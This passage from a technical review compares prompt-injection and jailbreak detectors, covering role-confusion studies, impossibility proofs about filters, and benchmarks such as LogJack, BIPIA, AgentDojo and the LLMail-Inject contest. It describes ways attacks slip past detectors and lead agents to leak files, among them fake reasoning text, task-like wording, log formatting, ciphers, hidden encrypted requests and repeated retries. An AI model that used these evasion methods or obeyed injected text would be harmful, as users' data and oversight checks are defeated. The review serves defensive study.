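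sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ],

where D measures how much the model's outputs differ when the probe moves from the data to the instructions, and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs and ignored the boundary would score zero.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, because the set of possible outputs is too large. Zverev and colleagues instead use probes with a one-word answer that would otherwise be very unlikely to appear. In one example, the model is asked to judge the sentiment of a statement about a product launch, and the statement ends with a request to name a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has followed the request. The practical score counts only probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, and is the share of these that it leaves unanswered when they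 are in the data. A model that answers 80 probes as instructions and 60 of those as data scores 25%.

Zverev and colleagues tested nine models on 9,160 such examples. With no special precautions, scores ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 73.2% for Google's Gemma-2B. More capable models often scored lower, perhaps because a stronger model can do the assigned task and answer the probe as well. GPT-4, for example, scored 20.8%, while GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. Further training raised the average for seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of probes they answered when given as proper instructions fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

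These figures overstate the problem somewhat. The models had no separate input for data, so the test put the data in the user's message, where models are trained to follow instructions. Careful prompting raised GPT-4's score to 95.3% with no loss of usefulness, though Zverev and colleagues warn that GPT-4 had helped write the test. The models are also two years old. But even at its best, GPT-4 answered hundreds of probes it had been told to ignore.

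In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the cause inside newer models. Chat models receive text inside tags that mark its role, such as "user" or "tool". Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tag from the model's internal state. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

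The researchers then labelled real users' messages as tool output, to simulate an injection that imitates a user. In four models, the probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. The models' internal representations therefore depended more on the text's style than on its label.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, keeping the command fixed and varying the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least user-like and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most user-like. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold in the largest models.

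Role confusion affects direct jailbreaks as well as injection, however. Ye and colleagues tested both with text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Adding this text to a user's message raised the success rate of harmful requests from at most 4% to between 17% and 52% on three GPT-5 models, and above 80% on three other OpenAI models. Placing it in a web page made an agent leak a file in 56% to 70% of attempts. When they kept the argument but rewrote the fake reasoning in a plainer style, the success rate in the user-message test fell from 61% to 10%.

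In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data that a fix could enforce. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that outsiders can always trick into using its privileges for them. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in unlimited ways.

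All of this explains why models follow injections, but a detector may still catch them because it is a separate program with a narrower job and does not have to carry out the user's task. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested whether fifteen models followed injections in web pages and whether they could recognise them. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it separately. Some of that overlap may come from over-flagging, since even strong detectors in the test rejected many harmless pages. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models follow injections because they cannot recognise them.

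A model can also resist injected instructions without reporting them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave 4,300 human-written injections to Llama 3.3 70B and to SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injection. Neither model sent the email that the attackers wanted. When asked to report suspicious content, the original model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. Training the model to ignore injected text seems to have made it less likely to report that text.

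Role confusion might even help detectors. Ye and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when text tagged as tool output registers internally as the user's. This alarm would miss a jailbreak written in ordinary user style, because the tag and the internal reading would agree. Microsoft's experimental TaskTracker similarly compares the model's internal state before and after it reads outside text. Both methods need access to that internal state, which customers of a hosted model usually do not have.

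### Checking the result

A defender who misses an attack in the input may still catch its result, and this often seems easier with jailbreaks. If a user tricks a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon, a second classifier can read the answer and block it without knowing how the user obtained it. An attacker who injects instructions may only want the assistant to forward an email, which assistants routinely do for legitimate users, so the result may not reveal the attack.

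In *The Framing Gap* (2026), an agent ignored all ten classes of openly worded injection. But when the experimenters reworded the same instruction to leak data so that it read like part of the task, the agent complied 52% of the time on average, and 100% of the time for some wordings. A check on outgoing data stopped every plain-text leak, but leaks encoded with a simple cipher that the check was not built to handle got through 33% of the time.

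The contrast depends on the attacker's goal, though. A check for dangerous answers does not help against a jailbreak that extracts a system prompt or gets a sales bot to offer an unauthorised discount, unless the check has access to the prompt's contents or the discount rules. A user can also ask for an encoded answer, just as an injection can encode stolen data.

An injected action looks ordinary only to a checker without access to the user's task. OpenAI's check compares the action with the user's request, but this comparison becomes less informative as Bob gives his assistant more freedom.

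### Why outside text may be easier to control

There is a good case that injected instructions are in some ways easier to detect than direct jailbreaks. Users give commands constantly, so a detector for user messages has to separate forbidden commands from permitted ones. Documents seldom need to give the assistant commands, so a detector whose input is labeled as a document could flag every instruction addressed to the assistant.

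*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) suggests that detectors can avoid flagging harmless tool responses, although many do flag them. On AgentDojo, a detector called Horizon-Labs flagged none of the harmless responses, while ProtectAI v2 flagged 30%, enough to stop 69% of the tasks. On another set of agent tasks, ProtectAI v2 flagged 67%. The flagged responses contained no instructions, and a typical one confirmed a password change. ProtectAI v2 flagged only about 1% of ordinary emails and web pages, so the unfamiliar form of tool responses probably caused the false alarms. A detector can achieve a low false alarm rate by missing attacks, but in *BrowseSafe++* a small detector trained on web pages both caught most attacks and raised few false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, was 98 out of 100 on raw HTML.

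The premise is weaker for some kinds of text. Emails are full of requests, most of them meant for the human reader. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an email about a team-building event in which the sender asks the reader to confirm receipt. A model that had been told only to summarise the email sent the confirmation. Hines and colleagues call this "accidental" injection. Agents also load files written solely to instruct them, such as skill descriptions, and flagging every instruction there would make the files useless. So the rule should work best on search results and structured data, and worst on email and material written for agents.

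Applications can also defend against outside text without detecting injections, because they often know which text came from a stranger and can limit what it triggers. David C recommends a rule, which grew out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to search Bob's mailbox, because the stranger can't. In *The Framing Gap*, two defences that do not inspect the wording reliably stopped the leaks. One was a list of approved destinations, and the other split the work between a model that plans actions and a model that reads outside text but cannot act.

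In Outlook, Microsoft lets the assistant draft an email but requires the user to approve and send it. This check works against injected instructions because the user does not share the attacker's aims, but it would be pointless against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

Permissions help against some jailbreaks. If a chatbot can access only the current customer's records, that customer cannot use a jailbreak to make it reveal anyone else's. But permissions do not help when the answer itself is harmful.

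These defences reduce the need for detection but don't make it easier. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an agent taking no direction from outside text will also ignore a genuine approval from a department head. The more an application is supposed to act on what it reads, the less its designer can rely on such restrictions.

### What formal results say about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that read each prompt before the model does and run much faster than the model. It proves that for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there can be a model and an attacker whose harmful prompts no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

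The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set up but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver must compute

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where *n* is the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square a number *t* times in sequence, and extra computers do not help. Whoever chose the primes can use them as a shortcut. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key, which makes the result look like random bits.

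An attacker can encrypt a request so that decrypting it requires solving a slow puzzle, then hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary-looking text. Language models make random choices as they write, so the attacker can generate this text by using the bits of the hidden message to make those choices. A specially constructed model can recover the bits, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and obey it. A faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can judge only the innocent text.

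The theorem proves that such a model can exist, not that current models behave this way, and Ball and colleagues admit that theirs is contrived. They reply that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a reason for caution, but one case is little evidence of how often theoretical weaknesses become real ones. A simpler form of the problem already exists because commercial detectors are often much smaller than the models they protect. An attacker can look for a language or cipher that the model can interpret but the detector cannot.

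The theorem applies whether the hidden request is in a user's message or a document, so it gives no reason to think injection is harder to detect, though a long document may offer more random choices in which to hide the request. The theorem doesn't cover a filter as capable as the model, but such a filter costs more to run and raises the question of who checks it.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's output. The result matters only where harm is hard to judge, as with a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. This supports the view that defenders get a second chance to catch a jailbreak, but only when the model's answer is openly dangerous.

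*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) has less bearing on detectors. Its theorem shows that a wrapper that rewrites unsafe prompts into safe ones cannot make every prompt safe if it also leaves safe prompts unchanged and always turns similar inputs into similar outputs. The theorem does not cover yes-or-no classifiers or systems that can reject prompts. Prompt Shields is a yes-or-no classifier, and an application can reject what it flags, so the theorem limits neither of the Prompt Shields checks.

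### Predictions

The arguments lead to different predictions, which experiments can test. A fair comparison of jailbreaks and injections needs the same false alarm rate for both and attackers who put similar effort into each. Comparing crude jailbreaks with carefully disguised injections would mostly measure the effect of the disguise.

| Claim | What tests should find if it is true | What would count against it |
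|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording hides injections | Text-only detectors miss more plain commands in documents than commands in the language of jailbreaks | Similar detection rates for both |
| Context resolves much of the ambiguity | The same detector catches more injections once it receives the source and the user's request, and gains less on jailbreaks | No gain, or an equal gain on jailbreaks |
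| Documents seldom command the assistant | A well-trained detector raises few false alarms on search results and structured data, and more on emails and manuals | Frequent false alarms on text without instructions, however developers train the detector |
| Defences learn familiar patterns, not who is speaking | Both attacks succeed more often once attackers reword them | Defences that hold up under rewording |
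| Harmful answers are easier to recognise than harmful actions | An output check stops more jailbreaks than injections, unless it also receives the user's request | An equal benefit for both without the request |
| Injection is easier to contain | Limits on an agent's actions prevent data theft even when the detector misses the attack | Continued theft through permitted actions, or limits that stop the agent from doing its job |

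## Tests on fixed sets of examples

In most experiments on detectors, the tester runs the detector on a fixed set of attacks and harmless texts and counts the errors. Because the texts stay the same, anyone can repeat the test on another detector. Microsoft's Prompt Shields has few independent results of this kind. Those results come from separate experiments on attacks typed by users and injections in outside text, so they don't show which of the two the service misses more often. Open-source detectors are easier to test, and their results show how much a score depends on the choice of texts.

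### Injections in cloud logs

Companies use agents to find out why their software failed. The agent reads logs, which are records of errors and events, and may run commands to fix the problem. Error messages often quote the input that caused the error, so an outsider can get text into a log by sending the software input it cannot handle.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) wrote 32 attack texts for this setting and 10 harmless error reports, and stored them among realistic records in Amazon's cloud. The attacks are meant to make the agent raise someone's privileges, change settings, send out data or run an outside program. Some are blatant, while others imitate the repair advice engineers leave for one another.

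Whenever the agent read a record, Shah's software sent the content to the detectors and logged their results without blocking anything. Prompt Shields flagged 1 of the 32 attacks, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source detector from ProtectAI flagged 1 attack and 1 harmless report. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails has no score because it did not inspect tool results when Shah ran the experiments in April 2026. AWS added an interface for checking tool results two months later.

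The one attack that Prompt Shields caught openly claimed to override the system. Shah reports that all the detectors flagged the same texts once the log formatting was removed, and suggests that timestamps, log levels and service names make a command look like routine operations. Shah gives no numbers for this comparison, so it is unclear how complete the reversal was. *MUZZLE* (2026) found a similar effect on web pages, where several detectors, including Prompt Guard 2, flagged injections on their own more often than the same injections inside full page content.

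The test has only 32 attacks, so its detection rates are imprecise. A detector that catches each attack independently with probability *p* misses all 32 with probability (1 − *p*)³². This falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 11%, so the exact 95% interval for Model Armor's detection rate runs from 0 to about 11%. The interval for Prompt Shields reaches about 16% and overlaps with Model Armor's, so the test does not show which service is better. Even the upper limits are poor detection rates, but they apply only to attacks like Shah's, which one person wrote by hand for one kind of agent. Tests on emails or web pages could give different results.

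Shah also does not say which Prompt Shields field received the logs. If they went into the field for the user's message, the service did not check for the six classes of attack that it checks for only in documents, including commands to steal data or gain privileges. The score would then partly reflect a setup error.

Some of the models running the agent recognised the attacks that the detectors missed. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the injection in 128 of 160 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 115, though Llama 3.3 70B never did. The texts therefore contained enough evidence for a strong model with information about the task to recognise the attacks. The Claude models are probably also much larger than the detectors, so the task information may not explain the whole difference.

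Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its bug bounty programme does not cover bypasses of its safety guardrails.

### Prompt Shields on typed attacks

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prompt Shields flagged 89.74% of unaltered jailbreaks and 58.92% of unaltered prompt injections. The injection examples shown in the paper are commands typed directly to a chatbot, with no document around them, so Microsoft would call both groups user prompt attacks. The gap therefore doesn't support Microsoft's claim that indirect attacks are harder to detect.

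It is also unclear which prompts the injection group contains. Hackett and colleagues started with 650 attacks from a public dataset and say they removed the jailbreaks, leaving 476. But the injection score of 58.92% matches 383 out of 650, and no whole number out of 476 gives that percentage. The other detectors' injection scores also fit a total of 650, so the reported figures probably include the jailbreaks. The separate jailbreak score comes from only 78 prompts, of which Prompt Shields flagged 70.

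The test had no harmless texts, so it could not measure false alarms. Meta's first Prompt Guard detected 100% of jailbreaks and 99.85% of injections, with Hackett and colleagues counting either of its two attack labels as a detection. In *PromptShield*, a research project unrelated to Microsoft's service, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) found that Prompt Guard labelled even the message "hello!" as an injection. A detector that flags harmless messages this readily can still score very well on a test made up entirely of attacks.

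Few other tests cover commercial services by name. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* identified 13 security tools, nine of them closed-source, but tested only seven because the owners of proprietary tools did not take part. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Azure Prompt Shields* has a space for benchmark results, but it is still empty.

Direct jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection are hard to score separately on public data. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) recommends a set of 5,000 prompts in which the single label "jailbreak" covers both prompt injections and role-play. HiddenLayer sells its own detector and ends the paper by recommending independent security companies like itself, but anyone can check its complaint about mixed labels by opening the datasets.

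### The same detectors on three test sets

*Passing the Test You Trained On* compares fifteen open detectors on injections in outside text. It uses three sets:

- BIPIA, a public collection of emails, tables and answers to coding questions, with attacks inserted into them
- tool responses from the AgentDojo tasks
- tool responses from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline, with attacks added to product names

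For the two agent sets, a program replayed the correct tool calls for each task without using a language model, once in a clean environment and again after planting attacks. Every tool response from the clean run is harmless because it contains no planted attack. Any response that changed in the second run contains planted text, so no one had to judge each response by its wording.

The detection rates in the table use a threshold at which the detector flags 1% of the harmless texts in the same set. The last column uses the detector's default threshold.

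| Detector | Detection on BIPIA | Detection on AgentDojo | Detection on τ-bench | Default false alarms on AgentDojo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 36.0% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 31.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% |
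| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it catches nearly three quarters of the AgentDojo injections but also flags 20% of the harmless responses in that comparison. Raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms to 1% makes it miss almost all the attacks.

Kendall's rank correlation measures how well one ranking predicts another. It is the share of pairs of detectors that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it was 0.01, so the better of two detectors on BIPIA had about an even chance of being the better one on AgentDojo. Between the two agent sets it was 0.28, so about 64% of pairs kept their order. Rankings by false alarms were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent sets, or about 83% of pairs in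 the same order.

PIGuard's training data explains its result on BIPIA. The published training set contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The attacks in the BIPIA test were new to PIGuard, but they came from the same source as those inputs and appeared in the same kinds of email, table and code.

The audit also found that PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts rather than inside tool responses. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool responses containing those instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on the attack text did not help when the surrounding text was new. A search for exact copies found none of the test sets' attacks in Horizon-Labs's training data, but its developers had trained it on tool responses with planted instructions.

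This makes LogJack's result less surprising. A detector trained mostly on chat prompts may never have seen a command inside a server log, but this is unconfirmed because Microsoft and Google have not published their detectors' training data.

### Ordinary wording and missing context

If ordinary wording hides injections, text-only detectors should miss more plain commands than commands worded like jailbreaks. Prismor, which was trained on prompt attacks, fits that pattern. It catches most of AgentDojo's injections, which openly address the model and tell it to change course, but misses most of the τ-bench attacks, which do not. However, the two sets also differ in format, and at its default threshold Prismor flagged 46.2% of the harmless τ-bench responses. Meeting the 1% limit there required a very high threshold, so wording may explain only part of the drop in detection.

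Results by attack type are better evidence because they come from one collection. Some injections in BIPIA are instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and every other detector caught 20% or less. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a confusingly named open-source tool, "prompt-shield", found that pattern matching caught at most 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections on three outside test sets.

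Another prediction was that a detector would do better if given the source of the text and the user's request. Sheltron, a small detector, accepts both. Labeling text as a tool response, instead of using a generic label, cut its false alarm rate at the default threshold from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. But the change mostly shifted the scores. With false alarms held at 1%, the detection rate rose slightly on τ-bench and fell on AgentDojo.

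Adding the user's request lowered Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo at that limit from 20.1% to 9.0%, and raised its false alarm rate on τ-bench at the default setting to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so its developers may never have trained it to compare a request with a document. The result shows only that developers can't assume adding context to an existing classifier will help.

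General-purpose language models handled the user's request better. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters read the request and a tool response and judged whether the response tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. They caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the agent sets at a 1% false alarm rate. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, could not have memorised the AgentDojo attacks because its training data ends six months before AgentDojo came out. Both models still did worse than Horizon-Labs, which is much smaller and does not take the request as input.

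Tests of larger models give conflicting results. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless inputs and missed 0.13% of injections, while a DeBERTa classifier, the type of small model behind many open detectors, wrongly flagged 28.41% and missed 22.03%. These are the developers' results for their own method. In *BrowseSafe++*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false alarm rate of the frontier models, but it rejected about 4% to 5% of harmless web pages, and its F1 score was around 85 out of 100. The same model could also detect an attack in one representation of a page and miss it in another, so the result can depend on how a browser passes on the page.

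### Prompt Guard at three thresholds

Jacob and colleagues built their benchmark to find detectors that raise few enough false alarms for everyday use. They imagined a model provider running one detector on all incoming traffic, including both ordinary chat and requests from applications that combine a developer's instructions with outside text.

The benchmark treats every chat message as free of injection, on the grounds that users are unlikely to attack themselves, and excludes toxic messages from one large collection of chats. A detector should therefore flag none of the chat messages. All the attacks are in the application requests, so the benchmark does not measure jailbreak detection.

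To make the attacks, they added a second task to harmless application requests, using four known templates. The simplest template only appends the new task, while others tell the model to abandon the first task or make the first task look finished. They took further attacks from an existing framework for testing prompt injection. The training and test halves use different source collections and different linking phrases, so that a detector cannot pass by memorising a phrase. They also checked, as well as they could, that the test half did not overlap with the training data of several existing detectors.

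On about 24,000 test examples, Meta's first Prompt Guard performed as follows.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

The detector gives 1.8% of the harmless texts a score above 0.999, so scores this close to 1 can't usefully be read as probabilities. Meta had reported a 71% detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate on its own test. The two tests used different texts, which could explain the different results even if the detector was the same.

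Two choices by Jacob and colleagues complicate the comparison. They counted only Prompt Guard's "jailbreak" label, because its developers told them it was closer to their definition of prompt injection. They also chose the stricter thresholds using the test data, and said afterwards that they should have used separate data. Using the test data favours every detector in the comparison, since a real customer must choose a threshold before seeing the traffic.

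On AgentDojo, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 catches 69.4% of injections at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 9.5% for the first Prompt Guard. But on BIPIA, detection fell from 36.0% to 10.4% between the same two versions, so the newer one isn't necessarily better for customers who mostly process emails and tables.

The benchmark also shows why AUROC is a poor guide for buyers. Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC (0.874) than InjecGuard, an early version of PIGuard (0.765). But at a 1% false alarm rate, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and Prompt Guard caught 12.8%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be usable.

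Jacob and colleagues trained a detector based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It caught 94.8% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. A version about the same size as InjecGuard caught 43.2% at 1%, so model size does not explain all of the gain. But they had trained their detector on the same attack templates with different linking phrases, and the other detectors may not have had similar training. PIGuard's scores on BIPIA and AgentDojo suggest that such an advantage can disappear on unfamiliar inputs.

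One of their experiments is relevant to whether the two inputs should be checked separately. They trained a second version without chat messages. With thresholds set for 0.05% false alarms on application requests, this version caught 70.9% of the attacks, while the version trained on both kinds of text caught 53.7%. On chat messages, however, the second version had a false alarm rate of 0.32%, compared with 0.06% for the version trained on both. A detector that reads only application data can therefore be more sensitive, which favours a separate document check like Microsoft's. The size of the gain is uncertain because results at such low false alarm rates varied with the choice of training examples.

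### False alarms from vocabulary and format

A security trainer who asks for a summary of an article about jailbreaks will use many of the same words as an attacker. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces NotInject, a test set to measure how often detectors flag harmless texts because of such words. The set contains only harmless texts, so every flag is a false alarm.

*InjecGuard* (2024), an earlier version of the work, explains how they built it. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of known injections and in a collection of ordinary user messages, and computed

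Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*_b(*w*) − *R*_m(*w*),

where *R*_b(*w*) is the rank of word *w* in the ordinary messages and *R*_m(*w*) is its rank in the malicious ones. In an invented example, a word that ranks 20th among the injections and 5,000th among ordinary messages has a difference of 4,980, which makes it a likely trigger. After filtering out words that did not belong, they had language models write harmless texts around the rest.

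*PIGuard* reports that leading detectors wrongly flagged about 40% of 339 harmless texts containing words common in attacks. This shows that the detectors relied heavily on vocabulary, but it does not estimate the false alarm rate in normal use, because Li and colleagues chose the words to trigger false alarms. Their own detector, trained with a method meant to weaken the link between these words and the attack label, beat the best earlier model by 30.4%.

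Some newer models do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests general safety classifiers on NotInject and groups the results by the number of trigger words in a text. Granite's false alarm rate rose the most, from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.54%. Two others raised no false alarms, but a classifier that never flags anything would also achieve this, so a perfect score on NotInject is only impressive if the classifier also catches attacks.

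Besides vocabulary, the position of text in a prompt can be a superficial cue. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) mainly studies language models with extra training to resist attacks. One trigger word raised refusals of harmless text by up to 50%. Moving a harmless task towards the end of a prompt raised refusals from under 10% to as much as 90% in some tests, presumably because attacks in the training data often come at the end. The paper also finds similar effects in separate detectors.

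Formatting causes false alarms too, and PIGuard's training did not remove these. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of passages from README files, the introductory documents of software projects. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that the rate fell to 5.6% when tables, badges and links were stripped out. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's tool responses cut PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7% without any real loss of detection. Developers can make this change easily, but at 1% false alarms, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections.

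Instructions meant for people are harder to handle. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), most false alarms on retrieved documents came from text such as technical documentation that describes system commands. Stripping a manual's formatting leaves its commands in place, so a detector has to recognise that they are meant for the reader. An attacker can also disguise an attack as instructions for people, as Shah did with repair advice.

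### One million documents

Many of these tests use a false alarm rate of 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how many documents the application reads and how many contain attacks. Suppose a company's assistant reads 1,000,000 documents, of which 10 contain an injection, and its detector catches 6 of the 10. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector also flags about 10,000 harmless documents.

| False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
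|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 6 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,668 |
| 0.1% | 6 | about 1,000 | 1 in 168 |
| 0.01% | 6 | about 100 | 1 in 18 |

If someone spends a minute on each alert, reviewing the alerts in the top row takes about 167 hours, and reviewing those in the bottom row takes less than two. If the application blocks what it flags, then in the top row it refuses about 10,000 harmless documents to stop 6 attacks. Better detection barely helps at that false-positive rate, since only about 1 alert in 1,000 would be real even if the detector caught all 10 attacks.

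This is why Jacob and colleagues report results at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If their detector performed as well on these documents as it did on their test, at 0.05% it would catch about 5 of the 10 attacks and raise about 500 false alarms, so about 1 alert in 100 would be real.

Very low false alarm rates are also hard to verify. A tester needs about 37,000 harmless texts with no false alarms to show, with an exact 95% interval, that a detector's rate is at most 0.01%. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless responses, but a detector with a true rate of 1% would also flag none of them about 3% of the time. A company can collect enough harmless text from its own traffic more easily than it can collect attacks, though someone has to confirm that the text is harmless. *Passing the Test You Trained On* recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool responses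 and counting how many tasks those false alarms would stop.

### What fixed tests cannot show

A fixed test counts every missed attack equally, whether or not the attack would have worked. Jacob and colleagues tried 200 attacks from their training data on four models and found success rates from 43% on GPT-4o to 59% on Llama 3. In LogJack, Llama 3.3 70B ran the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A detector that misses those attacks leaves the Llama agent at much greater risk than the Claude agent, but gets the same score in both cases.

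A customer cannot tell from a test set how common attacks are in its own traffic, or how often they resemble the ones in the test. HiddenLayer complains that public sets contain too many prompts from hacking contests, where the goal is often to make a model print a fixed phrase. Measuring a detector on live traffic would help, but that traffic may be private. *CorrectGuard* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a guardrail's correctness without reading the traffic.

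Public tests become less useful as developers train detectors on them. A higher score could mean that a detector has become better at recognising new attacks, or only that it was trained on the test examples. Customers of commercial services usually cannot check which. The vendor may also update a hosted detector after the test, so the 2025 figures for Prompt Shields may not describe the current version.

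The main limitation of a fixed set is that its attacks do not adapt to the detector. A real attacker can rewrite an email after the first one fails and, if the detector is open, test drafts on a copy before sending anything. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore treats its detection rates as upper limits. Its false alarm rates are more reliable because they do not depend on the attacker.

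## Tests against attackers who adapt

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates what an attacker gains by retrying. Spotlighting and a detector together cut the success rate of a single disguised injection from 62.8% to 6.6%, yet an attacker with up to 25 attempts always succeeded. The simulation may overstate the attacker's success because it assumes that guardrails weaken with each attempt. But without that assumption, 25 independent attempts with a 6.6% chance each would still succeed about 82% of the time (1 − 0.934²⁵).

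Even with retries, Eve's email has to get past the detector and still make the model act, and rewriting it to look harmless may make it less effective. An adaptive test has to check both for each attempt, because many texts that get past a detector would not make the model act.

### Microsoft's email contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest on an email assistant much like Bob's. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere ran it in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, 370,724 of them in the first phase.

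Each submission was one email. A simulated user then asked the assistant a fixed question, and the participant won if the assistant sent a set text to a set address. There were four levels:

- The user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, one of them the attacker's.
- The user asks for a summary of the ten latest emails, with the attacker's in the middle.
- The user asks about a project, and the assistant searches the mailbox, so the attacker's email has to turn up in the search.
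- The user asks about a budget, and the outgoing message also has to contain a profit forecast from another email.

Each level came with one of two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and one of five defences. These were Prompt Shields, TaskTracker, Spotlighting, a language model prompted to judge whether an email contained an injection, and all four combined. (The results tables list Prompt Shields as the "text-based classifier".)

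Participants knew which defence they faced. After each attempt they learned whether the search had found the email, whether a detector had flagged it, and whether the assistant had called the email tool with the right address and text. They could not see the assistant's answer or the exact name of the tool. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions met every requirement. The model called the email tool for 4% of the about 180,000 emails that reached it undetected. The contest also recorded how the model responded to the 183,000 emails that a detector flagged, and the model called the tool for 19% of those. Emails that led to a tool call therefore also tended to be flagged. Some of this gap is misleading, because participants also sent attack-free emails to learn how the detectors behaved.

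Detectors flagged about 21,400 emails that would otherwise have met the whole goal, while about 3,000 emails went undetected and met it. By that count, detection stopped about seven in eight of the attacks that would have succeeded. The share is probably somewhat higher where a detector was present, because the 3,000 include emails from levels defended only by Spotlighting.

The defences look much weaker when measured by how many teams eventually got through. The table gives this count for the fourth level, about the budget, with GPT-4o mini. It also includes two checks from after the contest, in which Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the model call the tool and measured false alarms on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

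| Defence | Teams that succeeded, of those that tried | Average attempts before first success, all levels | Detection rate on rerun emails | False alarms on Enron emails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not given | not a detector | not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
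| All combined | 16.6% | not given | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the rerun emails, but nearly a third of the teams that attacked it got past it. Participants had written many of the rerun emails to beat other defences, so the rerun was partly another fixed test. A team that can try hundreds of times also needs only one email to be among the 0.6% that the judge misses.

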